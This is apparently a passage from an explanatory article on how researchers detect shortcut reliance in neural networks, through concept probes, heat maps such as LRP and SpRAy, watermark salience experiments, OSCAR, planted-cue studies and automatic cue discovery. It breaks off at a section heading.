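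A second network predicted people's ages from their brain scans, with an average error of 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's predictions to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts together, and left 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status first among the other concepts, followed by sex and reaction time. All three correlate with age; retired people, for example, tend to be older.

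Rane and colleagues tested the five concepts that each method ranked highest, eight concepts in all. For six of them, they could compare the network's error on ordinary participants with its error on participants among whom the concept no longer correlated with age. None of the differences was statistically significant. They couldn't make this comparison for employment status because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

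They also tested whether each concept was related to the prediction after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. Only the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drank alcohol were, and these were also ICON's top three. The agreement is encouraging but partly expected, since ICON and this test both measure what a concept adds to the others.

### Whether variance measures importance

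ICON treats a concept that explains more of a layer's variance as more important. Lampinen and colleagues cast doubt on this in 2024. They trained networks to report two properties of a list of zeros and ones through separate outputs. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each property determined exactly one output.

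They measured a property's share of variance by predicting the representation from the property and comparing the squared error with the representation's total variance:

R² = 1 − (average squared error of the prediction) / (total variance).

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found that the easy property's share in the last hidden layer was over 50%, while the hard property's was only around 5%. Learning the hard property even increased the easy property's share, long after the network had mastered the easy one.

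The hard property strongly affected the network's answers despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between representations with and without each property, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. A large enough shift in one property's direction flipped the network's answer about that property for every input without changing its answers about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard property took a smaller shift.

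One reason for the imbalance is that networks learn easy properties first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard property before adding the easy one, the gap shrank. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard property in several ways, each leaving a different pattern in the representation. The gap disappeared when the team trained on the hard property first and also used a measure that counted every pattern of that property's four entries. An auditor normally can't control the training order or use such a measure. The bias also varies too much to correct with a simple formula. In one experiment, a common type of image network gave shape more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn.

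ICON's rescaling gives every activation the same variance, but this doesn't solve the problem because more activations respond to the easy property in these networks. Suppose a layer has ten activations, each +1 or −1. Nine are copies of an easy cue and the tenth is a hard cue unrelated to it. The output is the average of the first nine plus the tenth, so both cues affect it equally, but ICON would attribute 90% of the layer's variance to the easy cue and 10% to the hard cue.

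At the output, however, ICON would give each cue 50%, which is correct. This is the strongest argument for Rane and colleagues' advice to follow a concept through all the layers instead of reading only one. The output score reflects how the network has weighted its earlier signals, so a large but unused signal disappears there and a small but influential one becomes visible. Scores from hidden layers can suggest where a network encodes a cue, but the output score is better evidence of whether the cue affects the decision.

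Even at the output, the share of variance a cue explains depends on how common the cue is in the auditor's data. Suppose a hospital tag raises a network's score by 2, and the score otherwise has a standard deviation of 1. If half the scans have the tag, it explains 50% of the variance. If 1% of the scans have it, it explains less than 4%, although adding it to a scan still raises the score by 2. A cue that explains a small share of the variance can therefore still decide a few cases.

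ICON also assumes that the layer encodes each concept linearly. If a network uses a concept in a more complicated way, some or all of its effect goes into the unexplained share, along with the effect of any cue the auditor didn't include. In the skin-cancer networks that Rane and colleagues compared layer by layer, the unexplained share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer and 42% to 55% at the output. An unexplained share that large is a useful warning, but ICON doesn't identify what is in it.

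Interventions give better evidence of what a model relies on, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose their targets with methods that favour high-variance features. Researchers may therefore confirm that an easy feature matters without ever testing a hard one. A strong intervention on one feature can also mask the effects of others. Ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because most directions in the last hidden layer of the study's simple network had no effect on its answers.

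### When the label and the cue share a direction

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to get more out of probes by comparing their directions. He trained one probe for the correct label and another for the unintended cue at the same layer. If their weights are w_c and w_s, the overlap is

overlap = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖).

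It is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. Singh hypothesized that a cue does the most harm when its direction overlaps with the label's.

Singh tested this with two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. In one task, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the cue was either capital letters in the negative sentences or "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" at the start. In the other, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the cue was how many words the sentences shared. In the main comparison, the cue matched the label in 99% of the training examples. Singh trained each model in the ordinary way and then again with a penalty that discouraged overlap.

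| Cue | Model | Accuracy when the cue can't help | The same, with the overlap penalty | Accuracy lost without the cue's help, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 30.2 points |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 37.4 points |
| Speaker number | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 14.0 points |
| Speaker number | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 11.5 points |
| Shared words | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 15.0 points |
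| Shared words | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 13.0 points |

The penalty helped with capital letters and shared words but not with speaker numbers. For capital letters, the overlap after ordinary training was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma, but for speaker numbers it was below 0.01 in both models. Probes could decode the speaker number almost perfectly, so the overlap was a better predictor than probe accuracy of whether the penalty would help.

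With ordinary training, Llama showed a clear sign of relying on the speaker number, although Singh describes it as information that the models encoded without much harm. Llama's accuracy was 100% when the number was present and 86% when it was absent, a drop about as large as with shared words. The two-number example shows how this can happen. If the output is r₁ + r₂, the directions for the shadow and the mark are perpendicular, so their overlap is zero, yet the network relies on both equally. A model may therefore use a cue when its overlap is low, even if an overlap penalty has nothing to correct.

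The prediction was also less clear for shared words. In a separate set of training runs, overlap was roughly 0.06 to 0.15 for both shared words and speaker numbers, but the penalty helped with only one of them. Another method, which retrains a model with more weight on the examples it first got wrong, raised Llama's accuracy without the speaker number from 86.0% to 88.1%, so low overlap doesn't rule out every kind of repair. In all four cases where the penalty helped, the gain was exactly 10.0 percentage points. That is an odd coincidence across two models and two tasks, so someone should repeat the experiment before developers use overlap to decide which models need repair.

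## What a heat map can show about a model's evidence

Probes and concept vectors test for a cue that someone has already named. An attribution map scores every part of an input, so it might reveal a cue that nobody had thought of. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heat map. In the best-known success, a heat map showed researchers that a classifier recognised some horses by a line of text in the corner of the picture. But a controlled experiment in 2026 suggests that heat maps highlight such text almost as strongly when the model has no reason to use it.

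### How relevance propagation divides up a score

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind BiLRP, can also divide a model's output score among the pixels of a single image. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use it to produce a relevance R_p for each pixel p such that

Σ R_p = f(x),

where f(x) is the model's score for the image x. At each step backwards through the network, if the units in one layer have relevances R_j, a unit i in the layer below receives

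R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

Here z_ij is unit i's contribution to unit j, usually i's activation multiplied by the connection weight. The shares for each unit j add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

For example, suppose a horse score of 10 consists of 6 from unit A and 4 from unit B. Unit A gets two-thirds of its input from a text tag and one-third from the horse, and unit B gets all its input from the horse. The tag's relevance is then 4, and the horse's is 2 + 4 = 6.

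Many different heat maps can add up to the same output, so adding up to it doesn't make a map correct. Suppose a unit with relevance 1 receives +3 from a horse and −2 from the background. The formula above gives the horse 3 and the background −2. With a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero, it is known as the ε rule. The αβ rule divides relevance among the positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that add up to 1. Weights of 2 and −1 give the horse 2 and the background −1, while weights of 1 and 0 give the horse 1 and the background 0. Lapuschkin and colleagues used all three versions for different kinds of model.

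Gradient methods instead measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared gradient maps with LRP maps on networks that had learned to play the video game Breakout. The gradient maps were brightest around the ball rather than on it, in the places where a ball would have changed the prediction most. They also missed the tunnels that the networks had learned to dig through the wall of bricks, which the LRP maps showed. Newer methods such as Integrated Gradients combine gradients with the pixel values, so that their scores also add up to a difference in output.

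### The source tag on the horse pictures

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers for its 20 categories. One was a neural network pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges in several areas of a picture and computes a weighted sum of the results.

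The neural network had a higher average precision overall, at 72% compared with 60%, but the two models were almost level on horses, at 82% and 80%. The test scores did not reveal that the models recognised horses in different ways.

For one horse picture, the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map was brightest in the lower left corner, which contained a small source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the collection and found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had similar tags, which apparently nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use.

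Two interventions tested whether the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output and heat map hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a green meadow, the Fisher vector model classified it as a horse, which it had not done without the tag.

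The tag can't explain the whole score on horses, since four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. Many of the untagged pictures came from show-jumping events, and in those the Fisher vector model's heat maps highlighted the hurdles. The same model recognised boats largely by the water beneath them. When a boat hid some of the water, the maps showed the boat as evidence against the label "boat".

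### Sorting the maps into groups

Checking thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, and people can miss a pattern that recurs in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups the heat maps for one category so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each group.

SpRAy first shrinks each map, in these experiments to 20 by 20 cells. It then links each map to the maps most similar to it. If W is the matrix of links and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links for each map, the method computes the eigenvalues of

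L = D − W,

or of a rescaled version of L. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so researchers look for several eigenvalues close to zero followed by a sudden jump.

SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's heat maps for horses. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and similar surroundings. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. The same analysis found only one main group when applied to the original photographs or to the neural network's maps.

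SpRAy also revealed a cue that the researchers had missed when they looked through the neural network's maps for all 20 categories. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by copying their edge pixels outwards. Aeroplane pictures often have plain sky at the top and bottom, which this padding extended into smooth blue bands. In one small group of aeroplane maps, these bands were among the brightest areas.

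To test whether the network was using padding as evidence of an aeroplane, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the aeroplane pictures square in five other ways. All five lowered the average aeroplane score, random noise the most and plain sky-blue padding the least. Noise might confuse any network, so the test on pictures without aeroplanes is better evidence. Padding those pictures with a suitable plain colour raised the aeroplane score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. The network therefore used the padding as a cue, though it still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves.

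### Watermarks on cats and dogs

The horse case had no comparison with a model that had seen the tag but had no reason to use it. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran such a comparison with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three versions of the dataset that differed in which pictures had a light, translucent watermark. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had it. In the balanced version, half of each did, and in the last version none did.

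They trained small image networks on each version and tested every network on all three versions. The table shows AUC multiplied by 100, so 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

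The networks trained on confounded pictures had learned a shortcut, since their AUC fell by 13 points when the watermark no longer predicted the animal. The networks trained on balanced pictures performed about equally well on all three test sets. A heat map that shows what a network has learned should therefore highlight the watermark much more in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones.

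Clark and colleagues made heat maps with five methods and measured how much the maps highlighted the watermark. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture, ignoring whether the importance was positive or negative. A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels got twice the average. These are the results for cat pictures with the watermark added.

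| Method | Trained on confounded pictures | Trained on balanced pictures | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same area of the same pictures scored between 0.99 and 1.24. The watermark stood out in every case, most strongly for the networks trained without it. A simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, gave the watermark a score of 1.79.

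Across all the networks, whether the picture had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in this measure, depending on the method. Whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced pictures explained only 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that heat maps mostly reflect how much something stands out in the picture (its salience).

### The same picture stored differently

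Another experiment suggests one reason for this. Image files normally store bright pixels as high numbers. Clark and colleagues reversed this and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But LRP with the ε rule and Gradient SHAP now gave the light watermark less importance than the same area had without it. Deconvolution and the αβ rule still mostly gave it more importance.

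Two models can give the same answer for every picture and still produce different heat maps. Suppose one model adds twice a pixel's brightness to its score, so a pixel with a brightness of 0.9 contributes 1.8. If the file stores darkness instead, the same pixel has the value 0.1, and an equivalent model starts with 2 and subtracts twice the darkness. The score is still 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, but the pixel's contribution is now −0.2. The first model's heat map therefore shows the pixel as nine times as important as the second's does.

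A pixel's contribution depends on what the file stores as zero, because a pixel with the value zero can't contribute anything. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already run into this problem with video games, where the black background would have received no relevance, so they used a different rule for the lowest layer.

Clark and colleagues also changed the brightness of whole pictures, using 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not lightness had predicted the label in training. The fifth, Deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks that had learned to use lightness as a shortcut.

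### How far the salience result goes

Heat maps may not have failed so clearly on the networks trained without watermarks. These networks had an AUC of 89.8 on clean pictures but 84.7 on confounded ones, where most of the watermarks were on dogs. The unfamiliar watermark probably shifted their scores for dogs slightly toward cats. If so, it affected their output, and a map that highlighted it was partly right. The map would still mislead anyone who took it as proof that the network had learned a shortcut in training.

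The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is harder to dismiss, though ignoring the sign of the scores may have removed useful information. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in nearly every picture in a confounded network, but shouldn't consistently favour either animal in a balanced one, so signed scores might separate the two networks better. The study also used one small network design and each method's default settings, and it didn't include a Fisher vector classifier.

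Maps can contain a trace of the shortcut even when R² is only 0.03. With the αβ rule, the average importance was 2.11 for the confounded networks and 1.77 for the balanced ones. This difference is far too large to be chance over 1,440 test pictures, but it is small compared with the variation between pictures. Someone looking at a single map could not tell which kind of network produced it, though it might be possible with many maps and a balanced network for comparison.

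### What survives of the horse case

The heat map suggested where to look, but the evidence that the Fisher vector model relied on the source tag comes from the two interventions. They would be equally convincing if the researchers had found the tag by accident.

The Fisher vector model's heat map highlighted the tag, but the neural network's map for the same picture did not, and the tags formed separate groups only in the Fisher vector maps. This is some evidence that the maps reflected a real difference between the models. Text in a corner stands out in almost any picture, but if that alone determined the maps, the tag should have appeared in both. The comparison isn't clean, however, because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two models and the Fisher vector maps were much coarser.

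Their argument about hurdles is weaker because they did not test it with a similar intervention. Both models detected horses more reliably in pictures with hurdles. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider but not the hurdle, so Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the network did well because the horses were facing the camera in mid-jump. This explanation is plausible, but after the watermark experiment, a map should not be enough to establish it. Testing it would require removing the hurdles from the pictures and checking whether the horse score changed.

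### A cue that helps without predicting anything

Even if a model uses the part of the input that a heat map highlights, that part may contain no information about the label on its own. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. It helps the model remove noise from another input.

Let the label be a signal s, which is +1 or −1, and let n be noise that is also +1 or −1 and unrelated to the label. The model sees two inputs:

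x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n.

For example, x₁ might be the brightness of a lung in an X-ray, which depends on both disease and film exposure, and x₂ might be the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on exposure. The best model subtracts x₂ from x₁, since x₁ − x₂ = s, the part of the brightness due to disease.

| Signal s (the label) | Noise n | x₁ | x₂ | Model's score, x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
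| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

If the four cases are equally common, predictions from x₂ alone are right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Predictions from the lung alone are right 75% of the time, because x₁ is 0 in half the cases and the prediction is then a guess. Predictions that use both are always right.

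In the two cases where x₁ is 0, the lung contributes nothing to the score and the empty corner contributes all of it, so LRP would assign all the relevance to the corner. The map would describe the calculation accurately, but a radiologist who saw it would probably conclude that the model had learned a shortcut.

An intervention can mislead in the same way. Changing x₂ alone changes the score, so by the definition used so far the model relies on the corner. But changing the exposure itself changes both inputs together and leaves the score the same, because the model uses the corner to cancel the effect of exposure. An auditor who blacks out the corner would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one who retakes the X-ray at a different exposure.

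A suppressor isn't unintended evidence in the usual sense, because it doesn't predict the label in the training data. Clark and colleagues warn that "correcting" a model that uses one may only make it less accurate. In the X-ray example, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%. They suggest that a model that includes race or sex only to remove their influence on a prediction may likewise be desirable. But race and sex are often correlated with the recorded outcome, and can then act as ordinary cues too.

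A model that relies on a suppressor can also fail in use. If a hospital buys a scanner that corrects the exposure of the lung but leaves the corner unchanged, x₁ becomes s while x₂ is still n. The model's score becomes s − n, which is 0 half the time, and accuracy drops to 75%. The model's makers might reasonably want to know about this dependence even though the corner was never a shortcut. A heat map doesn't show whether a cue is a suppressor or a shortcut, but they can tell by checking whether the cue predicts the label on its own in the training data.

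### Comparing maps from three models

If a single map mostly reflects what stands out in the picture, maps of the same picture from several models should share that part, and the differences between them may be more informative. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, base their method, OSCAR, on such a comparison. It requires three models:

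- the model under audit, such as one that predicts hair colour from photographs of faces
- a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which the suspected cue, such as the person's sex, is roughly balanced
- a model trained to predict the suspected cue itself.

OSCAR divides every picture into the same regions, such as a grid of squares. For each heat map, it ranks the regions by their average importance, and it takes each region's median rank over the test pictures. This gives one ranking of the regions for each model.

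The audited model's ranking may resemble the sex model's simply because both highlight the face. OSCAR therefore uses linear regression to predict each of these two rankings from the reference model's ranking, and keeps the residuals, the parts that the reference ranking doesn't explain. If these are e_A for the audited model and e_S for the sex model, the main result is their correlation, called a partial correlation:

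ρ = corr(e_A, e_S).

A high value means that the audited model's map tends to differ from the reference by putting more weight on the regions that the sex model uses.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on hair colour in CelebA's celebrity photographs, fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, with sex as the suspected cue in all three. For the faces and X-rays, only 50 of the 10,000 training images broke the link between sex and the label. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays, and 0.89 for the brain scans.

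Hair colour and sex are so strongly linked here that a model that predicts hair colour almost predicts sex too, so the high values are not surprising. Adding training pictures that broke the pattern was a more useful test. As the researchers added them, the partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the faces, while accuracy rose for the group where it was lowest.

Linear probes would have missed this change because sex remained encoded in the representation even in models that relied on it much less. In one type of network, a probe for sex had an AUC of 0.98 when the hair-colour model had trained on the most biased data and 0.97 when it had trained on balanced data. For the X-rays, the figures were 0.92 and 0.91.

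### Whether salience can explain the correlations

The test pictures stayed the same and only the training data changed, so the pictures' salience can't explain why the correlation fell. The horse case lacked this control. But some of the fall was bound to happen, because a model trained on nearly balanced data is nearly a copy of the reference model, which leaves little for the sex model's ranking to match.

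A single positive correlation is less convincing, because subtracting the reference ranking removes only part of the shared salience. Suppose each of the three rankings is a mixture of the same salience pattern and its own unrelated noise, and every pair has a correlation r. The partial correlation is then

ρ = (r − r²)/(1 − r²) = r/(1 + r).

If r is 0.5, ρ is 0.33 even though no model uses a shortcut. The reference ranking is a noisy measure of salience, so some of the shared pattern remains after the subtraction. In this simple case ρ can't exceed 0.5, so salience with equal noise couldn't produce OSCAR's values of 0.76 and above. Salience could produce higher values if the reference ranking were much noisier than the other two.

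OSCAR tests statistical significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times and recalculating the correlation. This probably makes weak results look stronger than they are, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar importance and shuffling treats them as unrelated. The method also needs roughly aligned images, so that each region covers the same part of the face or chest every time. Achara and colleagues mainly used Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients. The watermark experiment didn't include Grad-CAM.

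### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Averaging over all the pictures can hide a shortcut that affects only some of them, or that appears in different places. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the three models' maps separately for each picture. For every square of the grid, it multiplies the two standardised residuals. The squares with a positive product support the correlation and form a shortcut map. A similar calculation, with the reference and sex models swapped, gives a task map of the squares that the audited and reference models share.

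The method then groups the pictures by their two maps, as SpRAy does with the maps of a single model. The main version describes each picture as a mixture of eight recurring patterns. For the faces, the task maps concentrated on the hair and the shortcut maps on the lower part of the picture. In one group, nine of the ten most typical pictures showed men, eight showed people with blond hair, and the model misclassified nine. Blond men were rare in its training data, so we would expect these errors from a shortcut based on sex. However, the researchers chose to display the groups with the highest error rates, so this 90% error rate isn't typical.

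The groups did help find errors in new pictures. The researchers formed the groups on half of the test set, measured how often the model was wrong in each, and used these error rates to rank the other half by risk. On all five datasets, the 20% of pictures ranked riskiest contained much more than 20% of the errors. An auditor with limited time could use this ranking even if the shortcut maps showed the wrong cause.

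Achara and colleagues tested the maps by covering an eighth of each picture. Covering the squares with the highest task scores reduced accuracy more than covering random squares in nearly every case. Covering the squares with the highest shortcut scores had a weaker effect. Accuracy often stayed the same or improved, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank for the chest X-rays but grew for the pictures of birds on land or water. The researchers call these tests inconclusive, partly because a covered picture is unlike anything the model saw in training. Covering an eighth of a bird picture would also leave most of the background visible.

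The salience objection applies more strongly here than to OSCAR. A map for one picture is noisier than a median over a thousand, so subtracting the reference model's map removes less of the shared pattern. A positive product can also come from a square that both models rank lower than the reference predicts, so a bright square on the shortcut map isn't always important to either model. Random squares are a weak comparison for the task maps because objects in the middle of a picture usually stand out. Covering the squares that an edge detector ranks highest would test whether the maps show anything beyond salience.

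Both methods need a label for the suspected cue on every picture, and enough data to train a balanced reference model. They could show that a hair-colour model relies on sex, but they would not have found the blue padding around the aeroplanes unless someone had already labelled it.

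## Looking for a cue that nobody suspects

Confirming that a model uses a suspected cue is much easier than finding one that nobody has thought of. An auditor who suspects a hospital tag can paste it into other scans and see whether the model's answers change, but this test requires knowing what to paste. Probes, concept vectors and OSCAR all need examples labelled with the cue, and ICON's unexplained share shows only that a list of concepts is incomplete.

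A heat map can lead people to a cue they didn't suspect, as happened with the source tag on the horse pictures. But that is a single success, and nobody knows how many other cues people have missed while looking at heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues ran a more systematic test by training models on data with planted cues.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The three tasks were judging children's bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. The planted cue was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern, or a blur over the background, and it appeared in only one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty. The spurious score separated the models that relied on a planted cue from the clean models, which did not.

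They then compared heat maps in three ways:

- Known-cue detection compares a reliant model's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high similarity is good.
- Cause for concern compares a reliant model's map of an untagged picture with a clean model's map of the same picture. A high similarity is bad, because an auditor who has only ordinary pictures would see nothing unusual.
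- False alarm compares the two models' maps of a tagged picture. A high similarity is bad here too, because the clean model would look as suspicious as the reliant one. A variant compares the clean model's map with the ideal map of the tag.

They measured similarity with an index that equals 1 for identical images, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag in hand X-rays. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, and Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative signals during backpropagation.

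| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant model and ideal map (known-cue detection) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model and ideal map (false-alarm variant) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Reliant and clean model, tagged picture (false alarm) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Reliant and clean model, untagged picture (cause for concern) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

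The maps highlighted the tag whether or not a model relied on it. On the dog pictures, the clean model's gradient map was even slightly closer to the ideal map (0.76) than the reliant model's (0.71). This fits the later watermark experiment, in which heat maps mostly reflected what stood out in the picture. All four methods did poorly on the background blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

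Adebayo and colleagues also conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heat maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but the values support this less clearly. With Guided Backprop, the reliant and clean models' maps of untagged pictures were very similar, but with the other three methods they were only weakly similar. Two clean models trained from different starting weights might differ just as much, and the measure doesn't include that comparison. An auditor also has only one model, so a difference from another model's map wouldn't help.

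TCAV, the test based on concept vectors, gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested a concept vector for each cue, TCAV revealed reliance on the tag and the stripe but failed on the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, the reliant and clean models gave similar results, so testing a list of concepts that leaves out the tag would not show that the tag matters.

The third kind of explanation ranks the training examples by how much each one influenced a prediction. When a model relied on the tag, its top-ranked examples for a tagged test picture included more tagged pictures. But someone who had never thought of the tag would not know to choose a tagged test picture or to check the training pictures for tags.

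### Whether people notice

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed models. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the models might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

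| What participants saw | Clean model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to conclusively reject the models that relied on the cue. Among people who were warned, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected these models.

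The explanations may still have helped a little. Among people who weren't warned, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median rating of the reliant models from 4 to 3 but left the clean models at 4. Influential examples lowered both ratings, so they made people more doubtful without helping them tell the models apart. These differences are only one point, though, and warned people who saw only predictions rated the reliant models one point higher than the clean ones. A median on a five-point scale is too coarse to show a small benefit reliably.

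### A classifier in place of the person

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain useful information that people fail to see. They replaced the person with a classifier, which receives one explanation and predicts whether it came from a model that relies on the cue or from a clean one. The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means it found nothing useful.

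For each planted cue, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models on generated images of simple shapes. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. These are the results when the cue was a small square in the corner of the image.

| Explanation | All images | Cue's class, square absent | Other classes, square absent |
|---|---|---|---|
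| Heat map | 79.9% | 83.7% | 59.0% |
| Influential training examples | 88.7% | 93.7% | 86.0% |
| Extracted concepts | 71.5% | 64.5% | 57.8% |

The last two columns matter most for an unknown cue, because an auditor who has never noticed the square may look only at images without it. In those columns, the classifier still usually did better than guessing. It also reached 72% to 80% overall when the cue was faint noise spread across the whole image, which gives a heat map no particular location to highlight.

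Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the earlier similarity measures. They created heat maps of pure noise, which contain no information about a model. These maps got a cause-for-concern value of 0.996, almost the same as the 0.991 for ideal maps that marked exactly the right area. Their own score separated the two, with 51% for the noise maps and 82% for the ideal maps.

This example shows that the similarity values are hard to interpret without a baseline, but they may also partly reflect how the maps were scaled. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.001 for two random images. The index's formula contains small constants that prevent division by zero, and any two maps whose values are tiny compared with those constants get a similarity near 1.

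The two studies measure different things, so both can be right. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person who doesn't know the cue can detect it, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether software can learn to detect any difference in the explanations. They trained their classifier on explanations from 140 models, each already known to rely on that cue or to be free of it. An auditor can't prepare such examples for a cue that nobody suspects.

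The classifier may not have detected reliance on the square, either. The reliant and clean models had learned from different training images, so their explanations could differ in other ways. In the researchers' idealised example, the influential training examples for images of the other classes without the cue gave no information, and the classifier stayed at 50%. With real models it reached 86% on such images, so it must have detected a difference that the idealised example doesn't include.

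### Proposing text cues automatically

Software can also search for cues by generating many candidates and testing each one. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for text, using two fairly small language models, BERT and RoBERTa. Both were trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label).

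GPT-4o, a larger language model, read small batches of examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word". It wrote each pattern as a line of code that could be run on every example. This produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed.

The researchers next tested whether each pattern predicted a label. They used the odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test on one part of the data, then do so again on a held-out part. They kept the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

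The next step is to check whether the model relies on a pattern by testing it on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one the pattern suggests. If the model relies on negation words as a sign of contradiction, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often when such a word is present.

Suppose 200 examples contain a negation word but are not contradictions, and the model calls 60 of them contradictions. Among 400 other examples that are not contradictions and have no negation word, it makes the same mistake 40 times. The error rates are r₁ = 0.30 and r₀ = 0.10, and the rate over all 600 examples is r = 100/600 = 0.167. The test statistic is

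z = (r₁ − r₀) / √( r(1 − r)(1/200 + 1/400) ) = 0.20 / 0.032 ≈ 6.2.

At the 1% level that Ravuru and Srivastava used, a pattern passes if z is above about 2.3, so this one would pass easily.

All ten patterns passed this screening on both models, so it didn't narrow the list. One reason is that the patterns overlap. For example, one requires "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Every example that fits it also has a negation word in the second sentence, so a model that relied only on negation words would make the extra errors on this pattern as well as on the negation pattern.

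### Rewriting the examples

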